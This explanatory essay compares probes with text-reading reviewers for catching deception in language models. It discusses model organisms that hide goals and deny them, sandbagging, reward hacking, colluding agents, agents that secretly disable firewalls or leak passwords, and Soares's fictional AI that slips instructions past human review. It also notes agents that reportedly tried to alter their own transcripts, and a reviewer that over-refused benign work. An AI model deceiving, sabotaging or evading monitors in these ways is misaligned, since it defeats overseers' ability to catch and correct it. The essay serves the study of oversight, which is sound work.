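The journal version of Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still no lie detector for language models* rejects several arguments that models cannot have beliefs, and treats the question as empirical. Their later *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for calling a representation inside a model belief-like. Roughly, it should track the truth where the model is well informed (accuracy), respect logic (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use). A high AUROC on labelled statements is evidence only of accuracy. To test use, researchers have to change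 the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as Marks and Tegmark did.

Smith and colleagues take a looser view of belief, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as having that belief. A model could then believe that the code contains a backdoor without any single internal structure representing that belief. So even if a deceiver must have beliefs about what it conceals, we would still need evidence from actual models to show that a probe can find them.

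### Deception that a lie detector could miss

The simplest way for a model to deceive without representing the truth is by reflex, such as automatically answering "No" to any question about misalignment. Smith and colleagues place such reflexes on a scale of deception taken from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its shape and cannot stop. An opossum plays dead when threatened, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false, and would play differently against an opponent who could not be fooled.

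It is often hard to tell where a model belongs on this scale. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. The training data rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have worked out how to conceal its reason, or it may just have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation, for example by changing what the model is told about the monitor, and see whether its summaries change.

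A model that denies its flaws by reflex is less worrying in one respect than a model that plans to deceive. It will not adapt when developers test for those flaws in other ways, so ordinary behavioural tests can find them. Those tests will miss a reflex tied to a rare trigger they do not include, as in Anthropic's sleeper agents. Probes caught those models, but Smith and colleagues question whether they would also catch a model that deceives on purpose.

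A model can also mislead someone without lying when it is sincerely mistaken. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. If the coding assistant had come to believe that its backdoor was an approved emergency route, its description would be an honest mistake. A lie detector would miss it, but a reviewer with the list of approved routes could catch it.

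A model can also deceive without saying anything false. The assistant might write, "I repaired the refund function and all the tests pass." Both claims are true, but a reader will wrongly assume that nothing else changed. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that were not false. A probe for statements the model believes to be false has nothing to detect in these cases, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude them from their probes' intended scope.

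Follow-up questions may close much of this gap. The FAR.AI team suggest asking the model whether it answered as it believes the user would expect if they had full information, and supplying the answer "yes". If the assistant knows that the shop would object to the backdoor, that "yes" is a lie, even though the original description was misleading but true. The method produces a lie only if the model has in some form registered that it misled someone.

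*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) describes how a model could mislead people without recognizing that it is doing so. In its fictional example, an AI system sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it not to deceive, and it has acquired an internal mechanism that stops any line of thought leading to deception. The laboratory's operators review unusually long instructions and often discard them. The system has no memory of the discarded ones, so it has evidence only that longer instructions bring longer delays. It extrapolates from these delays and concludes that its next batch has more than a 1% chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years.

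The system cannot consider how to avoid the operators' review, because the mechanism blocks that thought. But it generally solves hard problems by translating them into an abstract form. It turns the laboratory into a graph, in which some points represent operators and the numbers on the connections show how carefully each operator checks. It searches the graph and finds a solution, which is to send a dozen small requests first and the long one on a certain weekday. This gets the instructions past the operators, although no single step involves thinking about deceiving them. Soares argues that deception is useful to such a system because of a fact about the world, and that a good enough problem-solver can exploit that fact in many ways.

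Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific, and it is not evidence that any model works this way, but it does show that the premise is not logically necessary. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* adds a real case that involved no thinking. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. He had the program test each mutant in isolation and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and start again on release. Selection played the role here that a plan plays in Soares's story, so this case is closer to the stick insect than to a scheming model.

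Even Soares's system has something a monitor might read, because its graph records how carefully each operator checks and the plan depends on those numbers. A probe trained on spoken lies would probably miss them, but a probe trained to detect when a model chooses actions based on how closely people will check them might not. So the story is a stronger objection to lie detectors than to internal monitoring in general.

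### The Bird Labs experiment

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model organism that has a hidden goal only with enterprise users. One line in its instructions states whether the user is on the enterprise or free tier. When an enterprise user asks about GPUs, the chips that run AI models, the model steers them towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company. It denies having this goal. With free users, it behaves like the original model.

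To create it, the researchers instructed a teacher model to pursue the hidden goal only with enterprise users. They then trained the organism to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and replies without seeing those instructions, which put the goal in its weights. On new questions about GPUs, the organism recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users in 158 of 159 cases and never to free users. When questioned, it denied the goal every time to both groups.

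The researchers then tested whether a probe could separate these denials from honest denials of goals the organism never had. For enterprise users, the AUROC was 99.7%, and the probe caught 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 2%. For free users, the AUROC was 75%, and at the same false-positive rate the probe flagged only 2% of the denials.

The denial on the free tier is arguably true, so this result may not be a failure of the probe. The researchers trained the organism to have no goal when serving free users, and they suggest that this "persona" believes it has none. If so, the probe was right in both cases, even though the two sets of instructions differ by a single line. If it had flagged both, it might have been responding only to the subject of the question. The remaining 75% is still above chance, which could be due to a trace of the goal in the weights or a response to talk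 about Bird Labs. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

An audit can miss this deception if the deceptive persona is inactive at the time. If a developer tests the model as a free user and asks about hidden goals, the model will deny having any and the probe will classify the denial as honest, yet the same weights will still produce misleading answers for enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that ambitious audits before release must wait until personas are better understood. Monitoring the model in live use is less exposed to this problem, because the probe then reads activations while the deceptive persona is active.

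Another of their organisms answers maths questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming. The probe separated its lies from honest answers with an AUROC of only 63%. This rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the organism answering a maths question in its usual way. The researchers take this as evidence that the organism may not have believed it had the habit until it saw an example.

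That explanation may be right, but a wrong answer earlier in the conversation is also contextual evidence, which makes the later denial an easier kind of lie to detect. The AUROC rose for all eight organisms when the researchers added such examples. The explanation is also hard to refute, because any failure of the probe can be taken as a sign that the model lacked the belief. To count a failure against the probe, researchers need an independent way to establish that the model held the belief.

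### Proving a hidden belief in order to test a lie detector

To measure how well a probe detects lies about hidden beliefs, researchers need a model that definitely holds a belief it denies. But confirming that the model holds the belief already requires a way to detect the lie, a circularity that Cooney and colleagues point out. Researchers can therefore test probes only on cases where some other method can already expose the lie.

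Many researchers have avoided the problem by telling a model to lie or giving it a role that calls for lying. Smith and colleagues argue that this does not clearly produce deception. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer.

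In another test, models were told that a correct answer to a biology question would help the user build a weapon, and were asked to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. This explanation suggests that it wasn't trying very hard to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was more likely looking for a compromise between refusing and following the instruction to reply with a single letter.

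The chain of thought is better evidence, because a model that writes down its plan to lie leaves little doubt that it is lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. So they trained 13 new ones that reason openly about their secret and deny it in their answers. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it notes in its reasoning that the user is female and writes *allée*, the feminine form. When asked directly, it claims not to know the user's gender. The translation matters as much as the reasoning, because it shows that the belief affects unrelated work and is not just a phrase the model has learned.

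But if researchers accept only lies that appear in the chain of thought, their test sets leave out every model that lies without writing about it, which are the models developers most need a probe for. Smith and colleagues add that a probe tested this way may be detecting verbal reasoning about deception instead of deception. Training a belief into a model does not avoid the problem either, because researchers still have to check whether the model adopted it, and sometimes it has not.

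How much this matters depends on what a developer wants from the probe. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *weak hope*, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a *strong hope*, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". For the weak hope, researchers need only show that a model does something harmful and that the probe helps to catch it, both of which they can observe without settling what the model believes. The strong hope requires them to verify the model's beliefs, so the circularity applies in full.

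Smith and colleagues do not think the problem is insoluble. They are more optimistic about studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. If the assistant denies that the backdoor exists and later uses it to issue a refund, researchers can tell that the denial was a lie without a theory of belief. Such cases should give researchers more reliable labels than conversations can, though an agent's behaviour may have innocent explanations that take work to rule out.

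### Reading the instruction instead of the decision

Even with correct labels, a probe may learn a different sign from the one its developers wanted. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, examined probes that had separated colluding groups of AI agents from honest ones almost perfectly. In those tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do.

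To separate the two, Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight agents, all copies of the model Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a target option. Colluders received a secret brief to push the target without being noticed. The new element was a group of refusers, who received the same brief plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along with it.

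A probe trained by the published method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 46%). Mohsin and Rahman then trained their own probe with refusers among the negative examples, and it reached an AUROC of 100%. When they reran the same public messages through the model without the brief and the private messages, the AUROC fell to 61%. The probe also flagged 59% of the colluders who had received the brief but never acted on it. In a second task, where a board reviews faulty code and the colluders try to get it approved, removing the brief cut the AUROC from 100% to 75%.

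Removing the brief also gave the probe inputs unlike any in its training, which may explain part of these drops. To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same brief and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices could not rely on the brief, because every agent had it. It separated colluders from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 98%, and with 73% after the researchers removed the brief. So the activations carry some sign of the decision, but it is not yet strong enough for a good alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best version of the probe caught only 45% of attempts, and more training examples did not help.

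Mohsin and Rahman also ran a test in which no agent received a brief. They trained some agents on the replies of colluders, which put the goal in their weights, and others on the replies of honest agents. The probe that had earlier mostly detected the brief now separated the two groups with an AUROC of 99.5%, and did almost as well on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. This is the study's best evidence for the premise, because there was no brief to detect. However, the probe may have detected traces of the colluders' writing style instead of a goal. Its alarm threshold also did not transfer to this test, and it flagged 21% of the runs with honestly trained agents.

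Mohsin and Rahman interpret these probes as mainly detecting an active goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. If so, a probe could be useful when an attacker has slipped an instruction the developer cannot see into the assistant's input. It would be less useful for distinguishing an assistant that plants the backdoor from one that was told to plant it but didn't.

Neither experiment covers an agent that starts to collude without being instructed or trained to. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe, without retraining it, to published examples of such collusion, and it did no better than chance. A simple classifier that counted words reached 89%, because those agents had discussed their plans openly.

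## How well probes detect deception compared with reviewers

Even if the coding assistant's internal states contain a detectable signal when it lies about the refund code, the developer still needs to know whether a probe would catch more of those lies than the current reviewer. Probes did better than reviewers in some published tests and worse in others. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers let the reviewer read, and some of the rest comes from where they set the alarm threshold.

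### One probe with two thresholds

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using statements preceded by instructions either to be honest or to deceive. They scored each new answer by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary chat replies.

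Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could match that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The published description sets the threshold at the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed, where a reply's score is the average of its token scores. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

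The probe had not changed, and it still ranked the answers in the same order. But developers act on a probe's alarms rather than its rankings, so it matters to them whether it misses 4% of lies or 27%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as reading another layer, could change recall substantially.

### Lying on instruction and lying from training

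Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally, then asked them again with one of 128 instructions, 64 encouraging honesty and 64 encouraging lying. Half of the lying instructions also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

One of the four detectors was a reviewer, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's answer and chain of thought but not the instruction to lie. Two were probes, one using the Goldowsky-Dill design and the other the team's own, which read the activations at the model's answer to "did you lie?". The fourth looked for a pattern in the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. All four tended to do better on more capable models.

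The harder test used the team's 13 model organisms, which were trained to keep a secret and deny it. The table gives median scores for the three detectors that do not read the chain of thought.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 91% | 75% |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 87% | 75% |
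| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 93% | 62% |

The reviewer scored 0.82 on the trained lies, well ahead of the rest.

On trained lies, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely better than chance. The team had set the threshold on ordinary chat, and it no longer separated the lies from the honest answers. The probes had lost some of their signal, and the misplaced threshold made them less useful still.

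To find out why the signal weakened, the team gave an ordinary model the secret as an instruction instead of training it in. The "did you lie?" probe detected those lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training had apparently reduced the probe's accuracy. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored 0.5, which is chance level. It seems unable to detect this kind of lie, whether the secret is trained in or given as an instruction.

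The reviewer's lead should also be discounted, because the team kept only lies that the organism's chain of thought gave away. As they point out, this favours a reviewer that reads the chain of thought. In the tests on instructed lies, four of the 31 models (Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models) answered without reasoning first, so the reviewer had no chain of thought to read. On these models it scored between 0.52 and 0.60, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84. On the models that do reason, the reviewer beat both probes on every model except MiniMax-M2, where it tied with the "did you lie?" probe.

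GPT-5.5 Pro can tell that an answer to a trivia question is wrong, but if it sees neither the reasoning nor the instruction, it has little evidence of whether the model lied or was mistaken. The reviewer did better because it could read the model's plans, and it would lose this advantage if the model stopped writing them down.

### Agents with a hidden task

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes in a setting closer to the problem developers face. They gave an agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second one. In one scenario, a user back from a trip to Cabo asks the agent to pay friends what they are owed. The agent with a secret task also schedules a transfer of 5,000 to someone else's account and labels it "resort fees".

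The scenarios came from two benchmarks. SHADE-Arena supplied 14 office-style scenarios, each run 25 times honestly and 25 times with a secret task. BashArena supplied 628 programming and system-administration jobs. Each agent did every job once honestly and once with each of four secret tasks: giving a restricted user full control, disabling the firewall, downloading malware and leaking passwords.

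The team trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts. The tested models had written almost none of these, and few resembled long agent runs. The team applied the probes after every step by asking a follow-up question. The action-only reviewers read the user's request, the agent's messages, its commands and the results up to that step, and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A detector scored a hit if it flagged a step at or after the point where the agent began its secret task. Flags on earlier steps, or on any step of an honest run, counted as false alarms.

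With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. The best action-only reviewers reached 97.7% and 97.6%. These gaps are small, but they widen when false alarms have to be rare. On the same BashArena steps, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared one of the probes, the EFC design, with three reviewers: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and a copy of the agent. The next table shows whichever of the three had the highest recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

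| Agent | Best of the three reviewers | Reviewer's recall | Probe's recall | Reviewer's AUROC | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | a copy of the agent | 42% | 73% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 66% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| Kimi K3 | a copy of the agent | 76% | 92% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

BashArena is hard for a reviewer because honest work there looks like sabotage. In 610 of the 628 jobs, the agent can reach a database only after changing the firewall's list of permitted addresses. A reviewer that sees the command has to work out whether the job required it, while the agent's activations may already reflect whether it did.

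The result was less one-sided on SHADE-Arena. With Kimi K3 as the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the bad steps at a 1% false-positive rate, and the best probe caught 64.5%. With Nemotron-3 Ultra, the probes did better at a 1% false-positive rate, but at 5% Claude Haiku 5.5 caught about 89% of the bad steps, compared with 79% for the best probe. On the smallest Qwen model, no probe caught more than 14% at the 1% rate, so probing seems to need a fairly capable target model.

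Blocked requests and coarse scoring, rather than poor judgement, explain some of the reviewers' poor results when at most 1% of harmless steps may be flagged. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 3,434 of the 21,720 steps by the Qwen agent, mostly because a safety filter mistook the transcripts for requests about hacking. It refused about half of the bad steps and 5% of the harmless ones. The team gave each refusal the highest suspicion score. This credits Opus with catching the bad steps it refused, but it also gives more than 1% of the harmless steps the top score, so no threshold can meet the 1% limit and Opus scores zero. GPT-6.1 Sol had a similar problem on BashArena, mainly because it gave the maximum score of 100 too often and its provider blocked some requests. A developer that runs its own reviewer could switch off such a filter and ask for finer scores.

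The fairest comparison is therefore with Kimi K3, which also reviewed the Qwen agent but is not among the three reviewers in the table. It refused none of the SHADE-Arena steps it scored. On the two benchmarks, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the Qwen agent's bad steps than Kimi K3 did. The issues described above do not account for this large gap.

Another worry is that the probes may have detected the secret instruction instead of the conduct, as in the committee experiments of Mohsin and Rahman. The agent's instructions stated the secret task and so influenced its activations, but the reviewers never saw those instructions. The choice of harmless cases mostly addresses this worry. On SHADE-Arena, about 35% of the Qwen agent's harmless steps came from runs in which it already had its secret task but had not yet started on it. A probe that responded only to the instruction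 would flag all of those steps, so its false-positive rate would be far above 1%.

Still, the target could draw on the instruction when it processed the follow-up question. The test shows how well a probe catches an agent acting on hidden orders, such as a coding assistant that an attacker has hijacked. An assistant with an aim left over from training might be harder to catch.

The study's biggest gap is that it has no reviewer that reads the chain of thought. Hollinsworth and colleagues left such reviewers out because they expect the chain of thought to become less reliable. They may be right, but the chain of thought is still available for many agents today, and OpenAI found that reviewers that read it do better than action-only ones. The comparison was also slightly uneven for Kimi K3, because that model's conversation format keeps its earlier reasoning in context. The probe used activations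 computed with that reasoning present, while the reviewer couldn't read it. The study therefore supports replacing an action-only reviewer with a probe, but it doesn't show whether a developer who can read the chain of thought should stop doing so.

### Lies that the text does not give away

A probe should have its greatest advantage over a reviewer when nothing in the transcript shows that a statement is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested three such cases.

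The team first used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. All four probe designs separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%, except on the smallest model. The team argues that a reviewer with the same censorship would be useless here. But Claude Haiku 4.5, an American model, labeled the answers by reading only the text, so a reviewer from another developer can do this job. The team kept only the clearest answers and set aside 81–92% of what each model wrote.

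The second case was the exam in which a note about the answer key gives a model a reason to answer against its own belief. The team set the threshold on training data and applied it unchanged. On the more capable models, the axial probe caught between 53% and 97% of the lies and wrongly flagged at most 7% of the honest answers. The simpler probes, which read a single token, never caught more than 42% of the lies when the reasoning had been removed. This comparison is the best evidence for using the more elaborate probes.

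The third case was a set of eight model organisms with hidden goals or habits, seven of them built by Cooney and colleagues. The team removed the chain of thought, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the organism's false denials with its honest ones. They also tried *self-report*, a method that takes much less compute and uses no activations. It takes the probabilities that the organism gives to replying "No" and "Yes", and treats a leaning towards "No" as a sign of lying. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

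| What the organism hides | Probe's AUROC | Probe's recall | Self-report's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers enterprise users to Bird Labs | 99.7% | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 94% | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 91% | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 91% | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 90% | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes that the user is a man | 83% | 25% | 61% |
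| Assumes that the user is a woman | 81% | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 63% | 5% | 6% |

The probe has a high median AUROC of 90.8% but a median recall of only 40%, so for a typical organism it misses more than half of the lies. On average, it does no better than self-report, which involves asking the organism and measuring how confident it is in its answer. Self-report has a median AUROC of 91.3% and a median recall of 39%. With the agents, however, the best probes caught more bad steps than self-report at a 1% false-positive rate.

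Self-report might stop working sooner if a model learned to deny things with full confidence. For now, any probe ought to beat it, and many studies of probes would be easier to interpret if they included it as a baseline.

### Why two studies of the same organisms disagree

Cooney and colleagues concluded that probes transfer poorly to trained lies, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found their probes highly effective on largely the same model organisms. Part of this disagreement comes from using different metrics. The scores of 0.50 to 0.65 are balanced accuracies at a fixed threshold, while the scores of 63% to 99.7% are AUROCs.

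A gap remains when both probes are scored by AUROC. On the seven types of organism they share, the "did you lie?" probe had a median of 75% and the axial probe 94%. To find the cause, Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained single-layer linear probes on their own data and tested them. These reached medians of 74–86%, depending on the layer. Reading many layers and tokens therefore accounts for at least 9 of the 19 points, and possibly all of them.

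The other differences could account for at most about 11 points, and nobody has separated them:

- Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on lies about which country a city is in, while the other team used 28 families of material.
- The honest answers differed. In one study the organism truthfully answered control questions, such as whether it knew the user's age. In the other it truthfully denied goals that belonged to other organisms.
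- Cooney and colleagues averaged over organisms built on two base models, and the other team used only the newer one.

The 94% was also helped by the chain of thought, which the team left in the input for that comparison. These organisms' secrets are stated there, so a reviewer could have read them too. With the chain of thought removed and the follow-up question added, as in the table above, the median for the seven organisms is about 90%. On the organism that underperforms at maths, the older and simpler probe did slightly better, at roughly 74% against 70%.

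The new probe's recall of 40% with 2% false alarms equals a balanced accuracy of (0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69 on the older study's scale. That is close to the 0.65 of the "did you lie?" probe and well below the reviewer's 0.82. The comparison is rough, because a looser threshold would raise the new probe's figure and the reviewer's score is inflated for the reason already given. But it suggests that the two studies differ less in their findings than in which number their summaries report. The better probes carry much more information about trained lies than the older ones did, but they still miss most of those lies when the rate of false alarms is kept low.

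### What such scores could support

Whether 40% is good or bad depends on what a developer hopes for. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope, which is to have one useful auditing tool among several, and a strong hope, which is to make confident claims about what a model believes.

The weak hope may be enough, because developers ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general, rather than to lying specifically, would still be useful. A model might also be unaware of its own harmful goal, so developers have to look for bad behaviour directly anyway.

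One reason to look for deception as well as bad actions is that a single bad action proves little. If the coding assistant once leaves a hole in the refund code, that may be a mistake it will never repeat. Evidence that the assistant knew about the hole and meant to leave it would give the developer much more reason to expect another. To act on a coherent plan without being caught, a model with the most dangerous kind of misalignment would probably need to be aware of its goal in many different situations, and so would have something to lie about.

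A short calculation shows how far the strong hope is from present results. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the assistant does or does not have some hidden goal. The assistant denies it, and the probe stays silent. By Bayes' rule:

odds of a lie afterwards = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate)

If a probe with a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 2% raises no flag, the odds that the assistant is lying are multiplied by 0.60 / 0.98, or about 0.61. The probability that it is lying falls only from 50% to 38%. To bring it down to 5%, the probe would need a recall of about 95%. Only the probe for the Bird Labs organism, at 94%, comes close. Asking more questions would help only to the extent that the probe's misses are independent, and they probably aren't for one organism with one secret.

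An alarm is stronger evidence than silence. With the same two rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.40 / 0.02 = 20, which raises the developer's estimate of the probability of a lie from 50% to about 95%. So a probe of this quality can give a strong reason to investigate a model but only a weak reason to trust one. This is roughly the weak hope, which Cooney and colleagues think the evidence supports.

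Even a recall of 95% on test models would not be enough, because the probe must also perform that well on the model being monitored. Cooney and colleagues set out the argument a developer would need to show this and found several steps that nobody can yet defend. One is the assumption that models do not make their lies easier to detect when they recognise a test. Another is the assumption that the researchers who built the test models pushed them to evade detection at least as hard as ordinary training might push a real model.

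### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

Researchers train a detector on the lies they have thought of, and a reviewer with general knowledge might do better on lies they haven't. Aletheia's Quest, a contest held in July 2026, offers some evidence. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for models of 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions further trained to lie. One set of entries could use only text and a small trusted reviewer, Qwen 3.5 9B. The other could also use the target model's activations and output probabilities.

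Two researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, led the competition for most of the month and published a detailed account. The organisers' baseline reviewer, which simply judged the conversation, had an average AUROC of 75.8%. The three baseline probes averaged between 56.5% and 64.4%, but their results varied widely. One reached 99% on one model, while another scored 34% on a different model with the same dataset, which is worse than guessing. When the team tested five linear probes on a wider range of datasets, each ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset unlike its training data.

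The baseline reviewer was not reliable either, scoring 96% on one of the contest's two datasets and between 53% and 61% on the other. EleutherAI's team improved it by splitting its task into steps. The reviewer first answered the user's question itself, without seeing the target's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of claims, without the persuasive wording, and judged whether any claim was false or misleading. It made this judgement twice, with the order of the two options swapped, to cancel any preference for the first. These changes raised the average AUROC to 92.6%.

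For the other track, the team kept the same reviewer and added information from inside the target. They showed the target its own conversation as if it were someone else's, asked whether the reply was honest, and measured the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". They used a linear probe only in conversations where the target had used tools and the reviewer could find no claim to check. The average rose to 94.5%. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim propose judging a probe by how much a monitor improves when it also sees the probe's scores. The team's gain was about two points, and only some of it came from the probe.

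The contest also showed that a weak reviewer can sometimes judge a much stronger target, as the reviewer had less than a tenth of the parameters of the largest target. The lies were mostly about facts, and a small model can detect a false claim without being able to explain why the larger model made it. Checking facts would not be enough to catch the backdoor spread over three files. The team from EleutherAI expects this kind of fact-checking to become less effective as targets grow more capable, and notes that the contest hardly tested deception by omission or slanted reporting.

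Trained detectors that read text also struggle with unfamiliar lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to answer whether they had lied in a conversation. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, such as a chess program that plays badly because it faces deletion if its rating rises too high. Training on half the kinds of lie raised the AUROC on those kinds from 60% to 95%. On the other half it stayed between 70% and 75%, barely better than the same models with a good prompt and no training. Mixing more kinds of lie into the training data didn't help.

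The detectors carried over to new kinds of deception that resembled their training examples on the surface. A detector trained to spot models denying that they could draw with text characters also did well on the chess program, since both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not recognise lies told in a role. Qwen3-235B reached 98–99% with only a prompt and no special training, and models generally did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves.

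About a quarter of the labels behind these numbers changed when a second model with full information checked them, so some of the apparent failures to generalise may be disagreements about what counts as a lie. Even so, the results from Hopkins and colleagues make it hard to blame poor generalisation on activations. The problem seems to come from training on a limited set of examples of lying, which large general-purpose reviewers partly avoid because they weren't trained on such a set. Hollinsworth and colleagues got probes to transfer from artificial conversations to agents by using far more data than earlier teams had. The last fourfold increase in data still improved their results, usually by a point of AUROC or less.

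### Cheating, underperformance and open-ended audits

Some misconduct involves no lie at the time. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, as when the coding assistant makes the refund function return whatever the test expects. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models did this in 50–96% of their attempts on three common agent benchmarks. The researchers found a direction in the activations that accompanies the behaviour by taking the difference between average activations on simple made-up code examples. To check what the direction represented, they searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests instead of in use, and another a program caught cheating at a map-drawing task.

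Goodfire says that its probes catch reward hacking that reviewers miss even when they read the chain of thought. If so, this is one of the few direct challenges to reviewers with that access. But reviewers may also catch cases that the probes miss, so the claim doesn't show which is better overall. Goodfire also sells monitoring tools, so it has an interest in the answer. Its strongest argument, which doesn't depend on this comparison, is that a reviewer relies on an accurate transcript, while a probe can score activations as the model computes them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face also tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

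Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder for both methods to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. Methods that used only outputs failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Linear probes were more promising, but the obvious way of using them also had weaknesses.

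Cooney and colleagues quote the models' creators as saying that these models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If that is right, any probe that succeeded was detecting something other than knowing deception. Such a success would not support the strong hope, but the weak hope allows for it.

In all of these tests, the researchers had already decided what to look for, but an auditor often has to discover what is wrong with a model. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), tests this with models trained to have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and not to confess to them. An auditing agent, itself a language model, investigates each model with a choice of tools. The agent did best with tools that do not read the model's internals. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the benchmark as a case in which white-box methods failed to help.

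This is less damaging to probes than it may seem. A lie detector tests one statement at a time, so it can expose a secret preference for Bird Labs only after someone has thought to ask about cloud providers. Language models are good at finding that question, because they can try many conversations and notice something odd.

The choice of test models may also have counted against internal methods, because a lie detector can't do much if a model has no reliable belief about whether it has a hidden behaviour. AuditBench checked its models' behaviour but not their beliefs, and many of them were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which Cooney and colleagues found to be unreliable at describing itself. Even before it was trained to have any hidden behaviours, it reported having four of them in 17.5–20% of answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

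### Which method did better on which task

In the table, "access" means what the reviewer or other method without activations could use. Percentages are AUROCs and decimals are balanced accuracies.

| Study | Task | Access | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues | Instructed lies by models that reason first | Answer and chain of thought | Reviewer, on all models but one, where it tied with a probe |
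| Cooney and colleagues | Instructed lies by models that do not reason first | Answer only | Probe (0.84 to 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Cooney and colleagues | Trained lies about a secret | Answer and chain of thought | Reviewer (0.82 to 0.65), with cases that favoured it |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Hidden tasks in SHADE-Arena | Messages and actions | Probe on the Qwen agent (98.7% to 97.7%), mixed on the others |
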